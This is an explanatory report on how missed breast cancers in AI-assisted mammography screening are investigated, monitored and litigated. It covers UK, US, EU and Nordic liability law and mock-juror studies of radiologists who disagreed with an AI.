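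Investigators need the saved box marking what the AI flagged, the earlier images, the recorded reason for dismissing the flag, the time spent on the case and the number of other flags that day. A cancer found after a dismissed flag does not by itself show that the clinician was careless. In the Norwegian programme, without AI, Martiniussen and colleagues found 117 interval cancers among 30,242 women whose cases had gone to a consensus discussion that decided against recall. That is about one in 260, compared with one in 595 among women whom both radiologists had scored as negative.

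The director of screening should compare this arbitrator's dismissals with their colleagues' dismissals. If the problem was too many false flags, the hospital and the manufacturer should reconsider the threshold at which the AI flags an image.

#### A human flagged her and was outvoted

In this case, the first reader marked the distortion, the AI gave a score of 22, and the arbitrators decided not to recall the woman. Investigators need to test whether the arbitrators did so because they gave the AI's negative result too much weight. They need the first reader's mark and comment, a record of when the arbitrators saw the AI's result, and whatever the service had told the arbitrators about the kinds of cancer the software misses.

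Investigators can also compare arbitrators' current recall rates with older records. If arbitrators used to recall 40% of women flagged by only one human reader and now recall 20%, the AI may have changed their standard. The director of screening should then revise the arbitration instructions. The hospital should also send the case to the manufacturer, because the software failed to flag something that a person noticed.

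#### Neither flagged her

The exact score matters most in this history. If it was 57, the investigation should test whether the operating point caused the miss. The service can count how many other women scored between 57 and 60, and how many of them had cancer. If a lower cut-off would have caught this woman but also flagged 400 healthy women a year, the original choice may still have been reasonable. The group that approved the operating point should judge whether it was.

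A score of 8 suggests a different problem. The service should check whether the AI received the correct images and whether anyone had upgraded the scanner, then look for similar misses. If it finds several, the manufacturer should investigate. The service should also examine the human reader's part, including whether the reader saw the AI's negative result before looking at the mammogram.

#### Triage gave her one reader instead of two

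In this case, only one radiologist read her mammogram because the AI had given it a low score, and that radiologist cleared it. Investigators should review both the radiologist's reading and the rule that removed the second reader. They need the score, the triage cut-off, the software version and the evidence the programme relied on when it approved the rule. They should also check whether the radiologist could have asked for a second opinion.

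An experiment can estimate what the absent second reader would have decided, though nobody can know for certain. If the service mixes the woman's old mammogram into routine work and 6 of 20 readers flag it, a second reader would have had about a 30% chance of flagging it. If arbitrators recall half of the women flagged this way, a second reading would have had about a 15% chance of leading to her recall. With only 20 readers, the true chance of a flag could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

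The programme's leaders accepted the risk of using one reader, so they should add up the estimates for all the interval cancers whose images went to a single reader. One case cannot show whether triage is causing more missed cancers overall.

### Re-running an AI on old mammograms

A lawyer, patient or researcher can run current software on an old mammogram that only humans read, and the result may seem to show that the reader was at fault. In UK data analysed in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an AI marked the earlier mammograms of 93 of 293 women with interval cancers as suspicious, while the first human reader had flagged 21. However, the AI detected 85.9% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 90.8% for the reader.

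An AI flag raised in a later review is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI flags healthy women. In the Swiss study, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, the software gave a score of 50 or more to 51.4% of the interval cancers that radiologists considered potentially missed, but to only 13.4% of those where they saw nothing abnormal in retrospect. The percentage was also 13.4% in a comparison group without breast cancer. On these figures, a high score gives some support to a reviewer who sees an abnormality. If reviewers see nothing, the score adds little, although the group was small and the researchers could not check whether the AI had marked the right place.

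The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* used an AI system that was set to match the radiologists' average sensitivity. The AI flagged 126 interval cancers, compared with 39 for the first readers, but only 17.5% of all its flags were on women with cancer. That works out to roughly 6,000 flags on women without cancer.

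It also matters whether the AI marked the place where the cancer was later found. In the Norwegian study *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, 122 of 305 interval cancers had the top AI score, and the researchers reviewed 120 of these. The AI had marked the right place in 93, so recalling these 93 women could in theory have prevented about 30% of the interval cancers. But only 25 of the 305 (about 8%) had both correct marks and signs of cancer that were more than non-specific, and some of those signs were still too subtle to make a recall necessary.

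Someone re-running the software can also choose the cut-off after learning the outcome. In the Swiss study, 46.2% of interval cancers scored at least 25, but only 13.4% scored at least 75. Lowering the cut-off makes more cancers look avoidable but also produces many more false alarms. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, found that the share of false positives rose from 10.8% at a cut-off of 9 on the Transpara scale to 71.8% at a cut-off of 3.

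The software may also be newer than the mammogram. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* applied version 2.1 of Transpara to images from 2018 and 2019. The software marked the cancer's location in 16 of 46 cases and the wrong location in 11. Finding a cancer on an old image does not show that software could have found it in 2018, let alone that a radiologist working without software should have seen it.

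For these reasons, a later flag does not prove negligence. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* similarly says that the word "missed" should not imply negligence, because people judge visibility only in retrospect. But a box on a screen can be persuasive. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to convince them to excuse the radiologist who missed it.

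A fairer re-run would use a version and operating point available at the time of the screen, and would include perhaps 200 healthy women screened on the same machine in the same month. If the AI flagged the patient and 14 of those women, its flag would mean more than if it had flagged 60 of them. The investigators should also publish the location of every mark.

A hospital faces the same limits if it uses a low AI score to argue that a cancer was invisible. In the study of 46 interval cancers, reviewers classed one of the low-scoring cancers as a false negative.

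### Signals from the whole service

Individual reviews can explain why particular cancers were missed, but they are a poor way to notice that an AI has started missing more of them. To detect such an increase, a service needs to monitor all its screening results.

| Measure | When it is available | Possible reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Within days or weeks | A scanner upgrade, a new AI version or a different mix of women |
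| Overrule rate | Within weeks | Worse flags, tired arbitrators or a change in how far they trust the AI |
| PPV of recalls | Within months, after tests and biopsies | More or fewer false alarms, or a change in how often arbitrators recall women |
| Interval cancer rate | Up to three years after each screen, plus time to collect records | More missed cancers, faster-growing cancers or better record-keeping |

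No single overrule rate is correct. The senior readers in Aberdeen dismissed 96% of the AI's extra flags, and the German consensus conference dismissed 83%. A service should compare its rate with its own past rates, alongside PPV. If arbitrators start dismissing more flags and PPV rises, they may be getting better at filtering out false alarms, or they may be recalling only women with obvious cancers. Extra tests for a random sample of women with dismissed flags would help show which is happening, although most of those women would have tests they didn't need.

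Interval cancers are a more direct measure of harm, but they appear slowly. Houssami and Hunter cite NHS data from 1997 to 2003 with 5.5 interval cancers per 10,000 screens in the first year, 11.3 in the second and 12.2 in the third. A service that checked after one year would have seen only about a fifth of the three-year total.

A single service also sees few interval cancers. One that screens 25,000 women a year would expect about 75 from each year's group, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 58 to 92. If the AI raised the true rate by 20%, the expected number would be 90, so one year's figures might not reveal the increase. By the time the service had complete data, it could have been using the software for four years. Regional or national monitoring could detect the increase sooner by combining data from services that use the same version.

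The English guidance also requires an annual learning review of cancers diagnosed after an earlier assessment, to look for trends that individual cases may not show. Services using AI could do the same for all interval cancers, grouped by software version, scanner and the four histories above.

### Reporting an incident

When a review in England finds that a cancer was obvious, the service records a notifiable safety incident in the hospital's risk system and sends a form to the regional quality assurance team. The guidance says such cases will not normally count as a "screening incident", so further investigation is not usually necessary. Stopping there makes sense for an isolated human error, but an AI may be making the same error at every hospital that uses it.

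Device regulators have their own reporting systems. British hospitals can report problems with medical software to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme. In the United States, hospitals must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have contributed to a death, and the manufacturer if it may have contributed to a serious injury.

These systems work best when a device has an obvious fault. An AI with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when it performs as its manufacturer promised, so a hospital may see nothing to report. If the AI flagged the cancer and a clinician dismissed it, staff may record only a human error, even if hundreds of false flags contributed to the dismissal. The woman may receive her diagnosis years later at another hospital, after the service has replaced the software. Hospitals could reduce these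 gaps by reporting to the manufacturer every interval cancer that reviewers consider visible, along with the AI's score and marks, even when no one suspects a fault.

Few cases are public, and no detailed investigation of an individual cancer missed when AI read the image appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Most of what is known comes from research studies. The lack of published cases does not show that such misses are rare, because many interval cancers from recent AI programmes have yet to appear and services do not normally publish their reviews.

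### What a coroner may ask

In England and Wales, coroners investigate deaths that may be unnatural. Most deaths from cancer are natural, so few would lead to an inquest, but a coroner might investigate if a failure in care may have contributed. An inquest does not decide civil liability, but it can lead to a Prevention of Future Deaths report, in which the coroner asks an organisation to act on a continuing risk. Weightmans expects reports with concerns about AI to "start appearing" but does not cite any existing ones.

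The firm suggests that a coroner may ask what part the AI played in the patient's care and whether its output was advisory or determined what happened. In the first two histories, the output was advisory because arbitrators made the decision. In the triage history, the radiologist decided not to recall the woman, but the AI's score had already determined that nobody else would read her images. A hospital that described the software only as "decision support" would give the coroner an incomplete answer.

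Investigators are also likely to ask how much human oversight the hospital expected, how it trained staff, what safeguards it had against wrong outputs and whether anyone had raised concerns before the death. Weightmans points out that they could put these questions to managers, digital teams and patient safety officers as well as the clinicians who treated the patient.

To answer investigators' questions, a hospital may need its system logs, hazard logs, risk assessments, training materials and monitoring results. A woman can die many years after the screen, so the hospital needs to keep these records even after it updates or replaces the AI. Its contract with the manufacturer should also guarantee access to any logs the manufacturer holds.

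## Who is legally liable for a cancer missed with AI?

An inquest cannot award damages, so a patient or bereaved family who wants compensation has to bring a legal claim against the clinician, the hospital or the company that made the AI. In Britain and the United States, most claims will probably still be against clinicians and hospitals, because software makers are harder to sue. In the EU, a new law will make claims against software makers easier from December 2026.

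No court appears to have published a decision on a cancer missed by image-reading AI, so lawyers have to reason from cases about human error and about other kinds of products.

### What the patient must prove

| Claim | What the patient must prove | If the AI missed the tumour | If a clinician dismissed a correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinician | Care below the legal standard, and harm as a result | Strong only if a competent reader would have acted on what the image showed | Strong if the clinician had no good reason to dismiss the flag |
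| Hospital's liability for its staff | The same, and that the hospital answers for this clinician | As for the clinician | As for the clinician |
| Hospital's own negligence | Careless choice, testing or supervision of the AI, and harm as a result | Strong if the hospital ignored signs that the AI was missing cancers | Strong if the hospital gave readers too little time to check flags |
| Product liability of the maker | A defect in the AI, and harm as a result | Possible if the AI was less safe than people are entitled to expect | Weak, because the AI found the cancer |

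#### The clinician

Under English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what they did (*Bolam*, 1957), but a court can reject that body's opinion if it has no logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997).

In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, a case about cervical screening slides misread by screeners, the Court of Appeal considered three questions: what was there to see on the slide, whether a screener using reasonable care could have failed to see it, and whether a reasonably competent screener who saw it could have treated the slide as negative. The court upheld a finding of negligence even though the expert witnesses disagreed.

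Courts could ask the same questions about a mammogram that an AI had scored negative. The AI's result does not change what was visible, so a radiologist who missed an obvious tumour would have a weak defence. The 58-year-old woman whose reviewers disagreed about a faint distortion would probably lose a claim against the radiologist, because one competent reviewer would also have cleared her.

A clinician who dismissed an AI mark on a tumour had a specific reason to look at that area, but dismissing the mark does not prove negligence. In the London arbitration study, only about one in 26 AI flags that readers overruled was for a woman with cancer. A reader would have a reasonable defence if they had examined the marked area and found it unchanged since the last mammogram, but not if they had closed the alert without looking.

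The *Bolam* test depends on accepted practice, and clinicians have not yet settled on how to handle disagreements with an AI. As programmes adopt common rules, a reader who breaks them will find it harder to show that a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same.

#### The hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work. An NHS patient therefore normally claims against the hospital trust rather than the radiologist. In the United States, many radiologists belong to separate practices, so the hospital may dispute that it is liable for their negligence.

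A hospital can also be negligent itself, even if the radiologist did nothing wrong. Suppose the AI's flag rate halves after the hospital upgrades its scanners, and nobody investigates for six months. A woman whose cancer the AI missed in that period could argue that a reasonable hospital would have noticed the drop.

Hospitals are less exposed to liability if they adopt a workflow with good evidence behind it. A Swedish region that copied the MASAI trial could cite the trial's results to defend having only one radiologist read mammograms that the AI scored as low-risk. That defence would be weaker if the region had used different software or a less cautious cut-off without testing them.

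#### The maker

A patient who sues the maker for negligence must show that the company was careless in designing or testing the software. Product liability is usually strict, which means the patient does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the product was defective. A missed cancer alone does not prove a defect, because even an AI that works as promised misses some cancers.

An update that made the AI miss a type of cancer it used to flag would be better evidence of a defect, as would poor performance on a scanner that the maker had listed as compatible. A patient with a surgical scar would also have a stronger claim if the maker knew that the software often failed near such scars and did not warn hospitals.

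In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court ruled that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though nobody could have detected the virus at the time. A patient might similarly argue that an AI should not miss a visible tumour. But screening programmes tell women that some cancers go undetected, so the public can hardly expect an AI to find every cancer.

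#### Proving that the delay did harm

The patient also has to show what an earlier diagnosis would have changed. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was lymphoma, and the delay cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for that lost chance, because he would probably not have survived even with a prompt diagnosis. A patient in his position could still claim for provable harm such as extra pain or more extensive treatment.

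Many US states allow claims for a lost chance. The highest court in Massachusetts did so in 2008, in a case about a delayed diagnosis of stomach cancer. A common calculation is:

Damages = full damages × (chance before the delay − chance after it)

With the figures from *Gregg v Scott* and full damages of $1 million, the patient would get $1 million × (0.42 − 0.25), or $170,000.

The English rule would make it very hard to claim over AI triage. If a second reading would have given a woman a 15% chance of recall, she cannot show that it would probably have changed the outcome. Among 1,000 women in her position, second readings would have led to about 150 recalls, but no individual woman could prove that she would have been recalled. A woman would instead have to show that the one radiologist who read her mammogram was negligent.

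### What NHS Resolution tells hospitals

NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the NHS in England. In guidance updated in September 2026, it confirms that its existing indemnity schemes cover NHS care that involves AI. These schemes pay the damages and legal costs of successful claims, so a hospital does not need separate insurance because a radiologist used AI.

The cover also applies to pilot projects and research if a member of the main hospital scheme is diagnosing, treating or caring for NHS patients. It also covers private patients when their treatment earns income for the hospital rather than only for the individual doctor.

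The schemes still cover staff who use AI without approval, provided they are caring for NHS patients as part of their job. A patient harmed after a radiologist ran their scan through an unapproved program could therefore still be compensated. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence after a wilful breach of the hospital's processes.

NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the NHS organisation far more often than the AI's developer. It advises hospitals to require the developer to hold enough indemnity cover, and to agree with the developer on a clear way of recovering money after a claim. A hospital that agrees to carry the developer's risk, or has no suitable contract, could face extra liabilities.

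The guidance also warns that current product liability law "may not cover delayed harm". It gives no reason, but one likely problem is the ten-year limit on claims under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which runs from the date the maker supplied the product. Most interval cancers would appear well within ten years of the screen, but the hospital might have bought the software years earlier. A contract that lets the hospital recover its costs would avoid the problem.

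On the standard of care, NHS Resolution relies on *Bolam* and *Bolitho* and acknowledges that no relevant case has yet clarified how they apply to AI. It expects disputes about three things:

- whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to use their own judgement
- whether staff used the AI in line with its guidance, training and regulatory approval
- whether anyone disregarded known limitations or concerns about its performance.

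The guidance also advises clinicians to "always" check an AI's results before making a clinical decision. This is easy to apply to a radiologist looking at a marked mammogram, but it does not fit the skin AI DERM, which can discharge a patient before any clinician has seen the case. The guidance does allow AI to replace clinical judgement where someone has explicitly authorised it, so a hospital using DERM in this way should be able to produce that authorisation.

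Finally, hospitals should record their AI contracts, the permitted uses, and which version was running at any time. Staff should feel confident recording their own reasoning alongside the AI's output. In a claim over an AI flag that the reader dismissed, the hospital's ability to defend the reader could depend on those notes.

### Are clinicians a "liability sink"?

The Medical Protection Society, a member-owned organisation that supports doctors facing claims, believes that current law treats clinicians unfairly. In *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), it says that doctors may face a negligence claim if they reject a correct AI output. If they follow a wrong one, they may become the "liability sink", bearing the whole claim despite having little control over the software.

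In one of Medical Protection's hypothetical cases, an AI finds nothing abnormal on the chest X-ray of a 64-year-old man with a cough. Reassured by this, a consultant radiologist reports no significant abnormality, and the GP treats the man for reflux. Six months later he has lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within months. A later review finds an abnormality on the first X-ray that should have led to more tests. Medical Protection argues that both the radiologist and the AI's developer should be liable to the patient, but that the radiologist could currently bear all the liability.

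The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it defines a product mainly in terms of physical goods. According to the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, courts have held that software is not a product under the Act. The position may differ for software built into a physical device, because the Act also covers components. The law firm Bevan Brittan points out that Parliament passed the Act almost 40 years ago, without medical AI in mind.

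In 2025, Parliament passed the Product Regulation and Metrology Act, which gives ministers powers to regulate product safety. Medical Protection says the Act leaves liability for AI unresolved, because it does not explicitly define AI as a product or determine who pays when AI causes harm.

It recommends that the government classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, closing the gap in the 1987 Act. It argues that this would encourage doctors to use AI, push developers towards safer designs, share responsibility more fairly and protect the NHS from paying for defects in companies' products.

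The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its report in September 2026. Sarah Townley, a deputy medical director at Medical Protection, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a liability sink, but called it "disappointing" that the report made no specific recommendations on product liability law. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, is reviewing that law separately. In June, Medical Protection expected the Law Commission to consult the public on its proposals in the second half of 2026.

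#### How strong is the argument?

The "liability sink" argument is weaker for NHS hospital doctors. The trust answers the claim and NHS Resolution's scheme pays it, so the radiologist does not normally pay damages. The radiologist can still face a complaint, a disciplinary investigation or blame from colleagues, and product liability law would not prevent those. Doctors in private practice, who need their own indemnity, have more money at stake. So does Medical Protection, which helps them with claims and would benefit if AI makers paid a larger share.

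Strict liability would also ease only part of the dilemma. In the lung cancer case, the patient could sue the developer as well, but the radiologist would still have missed an abnormality that called for more tests. If the AI had correctly marked the tumour and the radiologist had dismissed it, the developer would have no defect to answer for.

The proposal is more convincing as a way to share costs. The NHS currently pays the patient and can recover money from the maker only if its contract allows this or it can show that the maker was also liable. If AI counted as a product, the NHS could ask a court to divide the damages without proving that the maker was careless. Taxpayers would benefit even if individual doctors did not.

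Medical Protection also supported a 2025 white paper with researchers at the University of York, which recommended that, until the law changes, AI should give clinicians information rather than recommendations. A mammography AI could mark suspicious areas without recommending whether to recall the woman. But a reader who ignored an accurate mark would still have to explain why, so the change would probably reduce the legal risk only slightly.

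### The United States

US negligence law varies by state, but patients generally have to prove much the same things as in England. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says healthcare providers in most states remain liable when they use an AI tool. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him describing a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents, which act with less supervision than today's image-reading AI.

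#### Why makers are hard to sue

Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, especially when a company provides it as a service. Even if a court does treat it as a product, the patient may need experts to show that a safer design was possible, and the company usually has the evidence.

Makers can also argue that their duty was to warn the doctor, who then had to decide what to do with the information. US courts developed this rule, called the learned intermediary doctrine, largely for prescription drugs. It suits a system that marks images for a radiologist much better than one that works alone.

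Federal approval can block some claims against device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not bring state-law claims over the safety of a device with premarket approval from the FDA. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, which most diagnostic AI uses. Many makers of cancer-detection AI will therefore be unable to use this defence.

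Contracts can also make it harder to hold an AI's maker liable. A maker's licence may say the doctor makes all medical decisions, or require the hospital to repay the maker if a patient sues. Medical Protection told an Irish consultation that clauses limiting or excluding AI providers' responsibility were a significant problem in practice, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026).

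#### How few cases there are

The closest US case is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a wrongful-death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts followed this reasoning, a developer could protect itself by putting the same clause in every contract, even where hospitals gave doctors little time to check the tool's output.

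Courts may not all follow it. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy. He was speaking about AI in general, not medical software.

For a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Mello and Guha searched US court decisions and found 51 cases in which someone alleged a physical injury from software. Most involved conventional programs, so they offer limited guidance on AI. Lawsuits that settle do not produce a decision, and a patient may not know that AI was used in the diagnosis. Missed cancers also take years to appear, so claims from today's screening programmes may not reach court until the 2030s.

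#### The American Medical Association's policy

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants lawmakers to decide who is liable before the courts do. *AMA* (2026) draws on a survey in which 81% of physicians used AI in their work, and clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would help them trust it.

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. In it, the AMA criticised contracts that shift a vendor's liability to others (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). On 9 November its House of Delegates went further, and the AMA will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection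 for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also holds that when a defective product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician.

According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants to protect physicians who use an AI as intended and still harm a patient because the product fails. Under its policy, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and other organisations that require doctors to use a particular AI would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

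A good argument for that last proposal is that a radiologist in a screening programme usually cannot opt out of the AI or change its operating point, whereas the organisation that chose it can do both.

Protecting radiologists who decline AI advice also addresses a real problem. If every dismissed flag on a woman with cancer could lead to a lawsuit, radiologists would have a reason to recall many more healthy women to protect themselves. Negligence law should already protect a reasonable dismissal, but a radiologist may have to go through a trial to show that the dismissal was reasonable, and mock-jury experiments suggest that jurors can hold the AI's flag against the radiologist.

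#### The case against a shield

A law that protects every physician who declines an AI's recommendation could leave a patient with nobody to sue. Suppose an AI draws a box around a tumour and the radiologist dismisses the finding without opening the image. The maker is not liable, because its product worked, and the law protects the radiologist. A claim against the hospital could fail too, because a hospital's liability for its staff normally depends on a staff member having been negligent.

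Unconditional legal protection would benefit careless clinicians most, because careful ones already have a defence. Lawmakers could limit the protection to clinicians who examined the area the AI marked and recorded why they disagreed. This would spare careful clinicians much of the cost of a lawsuit and encourage hospitals to keep the records that investigators need.

If the law protected physicians who follow an AI "as intended", a court would still have to decide whether a radiologist who accepted a wrong negative had used the software properly, because radiologists are supposed to read the image as well as the output. If proper use meant only following the instructions on the screen, doctors would have less reason to look for the software's mistakes. It is uncertain how much the threat of a lawsuit improves their reading. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant benefit from paying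 radiologists for accuracy.

If makers were liable for missed cancers but not for unnecessary recalls, they would also have a reason to lower the threshold at which their software flags a case, leaving hospitals with more false positives to arbitrate. Makers would probably raise prices too, and small companies might not be able to afford insurance.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well their systems perform. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Its position concerns regulation rather than damages, but less monitoring would leave patients with less evidence of a defect.

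The AMA's policy is a lobbying position and does not change the law. California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. Some Democrats in the incoming Congress plan to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful AI outputs.

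### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product, whether a company sells it alone or inside a device. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. AI software that a hospital bought in 2024 stays under the old rules, although a later update that substantially changes it could bring it under the new ones.

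Patients still have to prove a defect, harm and a link between the two. The directive helps them in several steps.

1. **Disclosure.** A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. For a missed cancer, this might include the AI's test results and complaints from other hospitals. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
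2. **Presumed defect.** The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence. It must do the same if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
3. **Presumed causation.** If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
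4. **Complex cases.** A patient may still face excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex. If the patient can show that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it.

The maker can try to rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the tumour was not visible or that the AI performed as well on cancers of this type as stated in its instructions. A low score alone would not trigger the presumption of an obvious malfunction.

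The directive also limits an argument that helped the developer in Alabama, because a maker's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else, such as a radiologist, also contributed to the harm. The maker can seek a contribution from the hospital afterwards, but it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. Medical Protection reads this as preventing makers from using contracts with hospitals to dilute their responsibility. The rule concerns only liability to the injured person, though, so a hospital should still check its contract for a clause requiring it to reimburse the maker.

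Patients can have up to 25 years to claim for injuries that take a long time to appear, instead of the usual ten. Makers are also responsible for defects caused by updates under their control. They can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

None of this helps a patient whose radiologist dismissed a correct flag. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against EU clinicians and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's law.

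Britain does not have to adopt the new directive, but Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December under the post-Brexit arrangements. A woman in Belfast could then bring a strict liability claim against an AI's maker that is not available to a woman in Liverpool screened with the same software.

### No-fault compensation in the Nordic countries

In Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland, most injured patients apply to a compensation scheme instead of suing. They do not have to show that anyone was to blame, so the scheme can pay without first deciding whether the radiologist, the hospital or the software made the mistake.

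Sweden's no-fault scheme compensates only some women with interval cancers. Under the Patient Injury Act, compensation for a wrong diagnosis broadly depends on whether an experienced specialist would have seen and correctly interpreted the signs that were there. If the tumour was invisible on the mammogram, the woman gets nothing. The scheme also covers injuries from faulty medical equipment, which may help if software fails more obviously, such as by attaching one woman's result to another's record.

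Suppose an AI in Sweden gives a mammogram a low score, one radiologist clears it, and a later review finds a tumour that an experienced specialist would have recognised. The woman can receive compensation without proving that the AI was defective or that the radiologist relied on it too much. If the AI had marked the tumour and the radiologist had dismissed it, compensation would still depend on what an experienced specialist would have done.

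Under these schemes, a woman still has to show that the delay made her worse off, and compensation is often lower than what US courts award. Since the payment does not depend on finding the cause, the hospital needs a separate investigation to prevent the next error. The scheme may sometimes try to recover money from the maker, but the patient does not have to wait for the result.

### Makers who accept liability

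Some makers of autonomous AI have accepted liability voluntarily. The best-known case involves IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first AI to make such a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in a GP's surgery or clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

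The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, says it takes responsibility for the software's diagnosis when clinics use it properly, and that it carries medical malpractice insurance. This makes sense because the staff who take the photographs may not be able to interpret them. In the main trial of 900 patients, the system's sensitivity was 87%, so it missed about one in eight people with the disease it tests for. To be compensated by the company, patients like these would still have to show that the error gave them a valid claim.

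In 2019, the AMA said that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance. Its 2026 policy extends similar demands to products that doctors use themselves, where it is harder to tell the software's mistakes from the doctor's.

In a more recent example, Doctronic is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah. The company has malpractice insurance, and Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability. He thinks the insurance may be a sign that more technology companies will accept part of the risk, particularly for semi-autonomous uses. But renewing a prescription is very different from looking for cancer. To set a sensible price for covering a cancer-detection AI, an insurer would need to know how often it fails and how late the claims might arrive.

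A hospital that lets an AI discharge patients on its own could require this kind of insurance in its contract with the maker. The policy should cover claims made years after the image was taken, even if the hospital has since stopped using the software or the maker has gone out of business. The contract should also define proper use. Otherwise the maker could refuse to pay because a nurse had photographed the wrong lesion or the hospital had changed a setting.

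## How do jurors judge a clinician who disagreed with the AI?

In the United States, a jury may decide whether a radiologist was negligent, and jurors seem to judge radiologists more harshly for missing a cancer that an AI had flagged. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this with mock jurors in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. When the AI had flagged a lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 78.7% sided against the radiologist, compared with 63.5% when the AI had missed it too.

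The researchers recruited 1,334 US adults. Of these, 682 read about the lung cancer, which led to the patient's death, and 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Each person saw one of five versions of the case, chosen at random. Participants then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*).

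The table shows the share who answered no, using figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Lung cancer | Brain bleed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed it | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 56.4% | 34.0% |
| The AI flagged it | 78.7% | 72.9% |
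| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 73.1% | 48.8% |

Most participants sided against the radiologist even when the case involved no AI. When an AI had correctly flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed, that share rose by 13.5 percentage points in the cancer case and 16.6 in the brain bleed case. When the AI had missed it too, the share did not differ significantly from the share with no AI.

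### Error rates as evidence

In the table, the false discovery rate is the share of the AI's flags that are false, or 100% minus its PPV. The false omission rate is the share of its negative results that are wrong.

Suppose an AI with the error rates from the experiment reads 1,000 scans:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 891 | 900 |

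The false discovery rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%. The false omission rate is 9 out of 900, or 1%.

If the AI flagged the patient, the defence would want the jury to hear that the AI had a high false discovery rate. Half of such flags were false, so a radiologist could have had good reason to doubt this one. If the AI also missed the cancer, the defence would want the jury to hear that it had a low false omission rate. The AI's negative results are right 99% of the time, so the fact that it missed the cancer too suggests that the cancer was hard to see.

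In the brain bleed case, the share of participants siding against the radiologist fell by 24 points when they heard the false discovery rate and by 16 when they heard the false omission rate. In the cancer case, the reductions were only about 6 and 7 points. With roughly 136 people in each cancer group, chance could explain differences of that size. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought the two conditions and their outcomes differed in severity.

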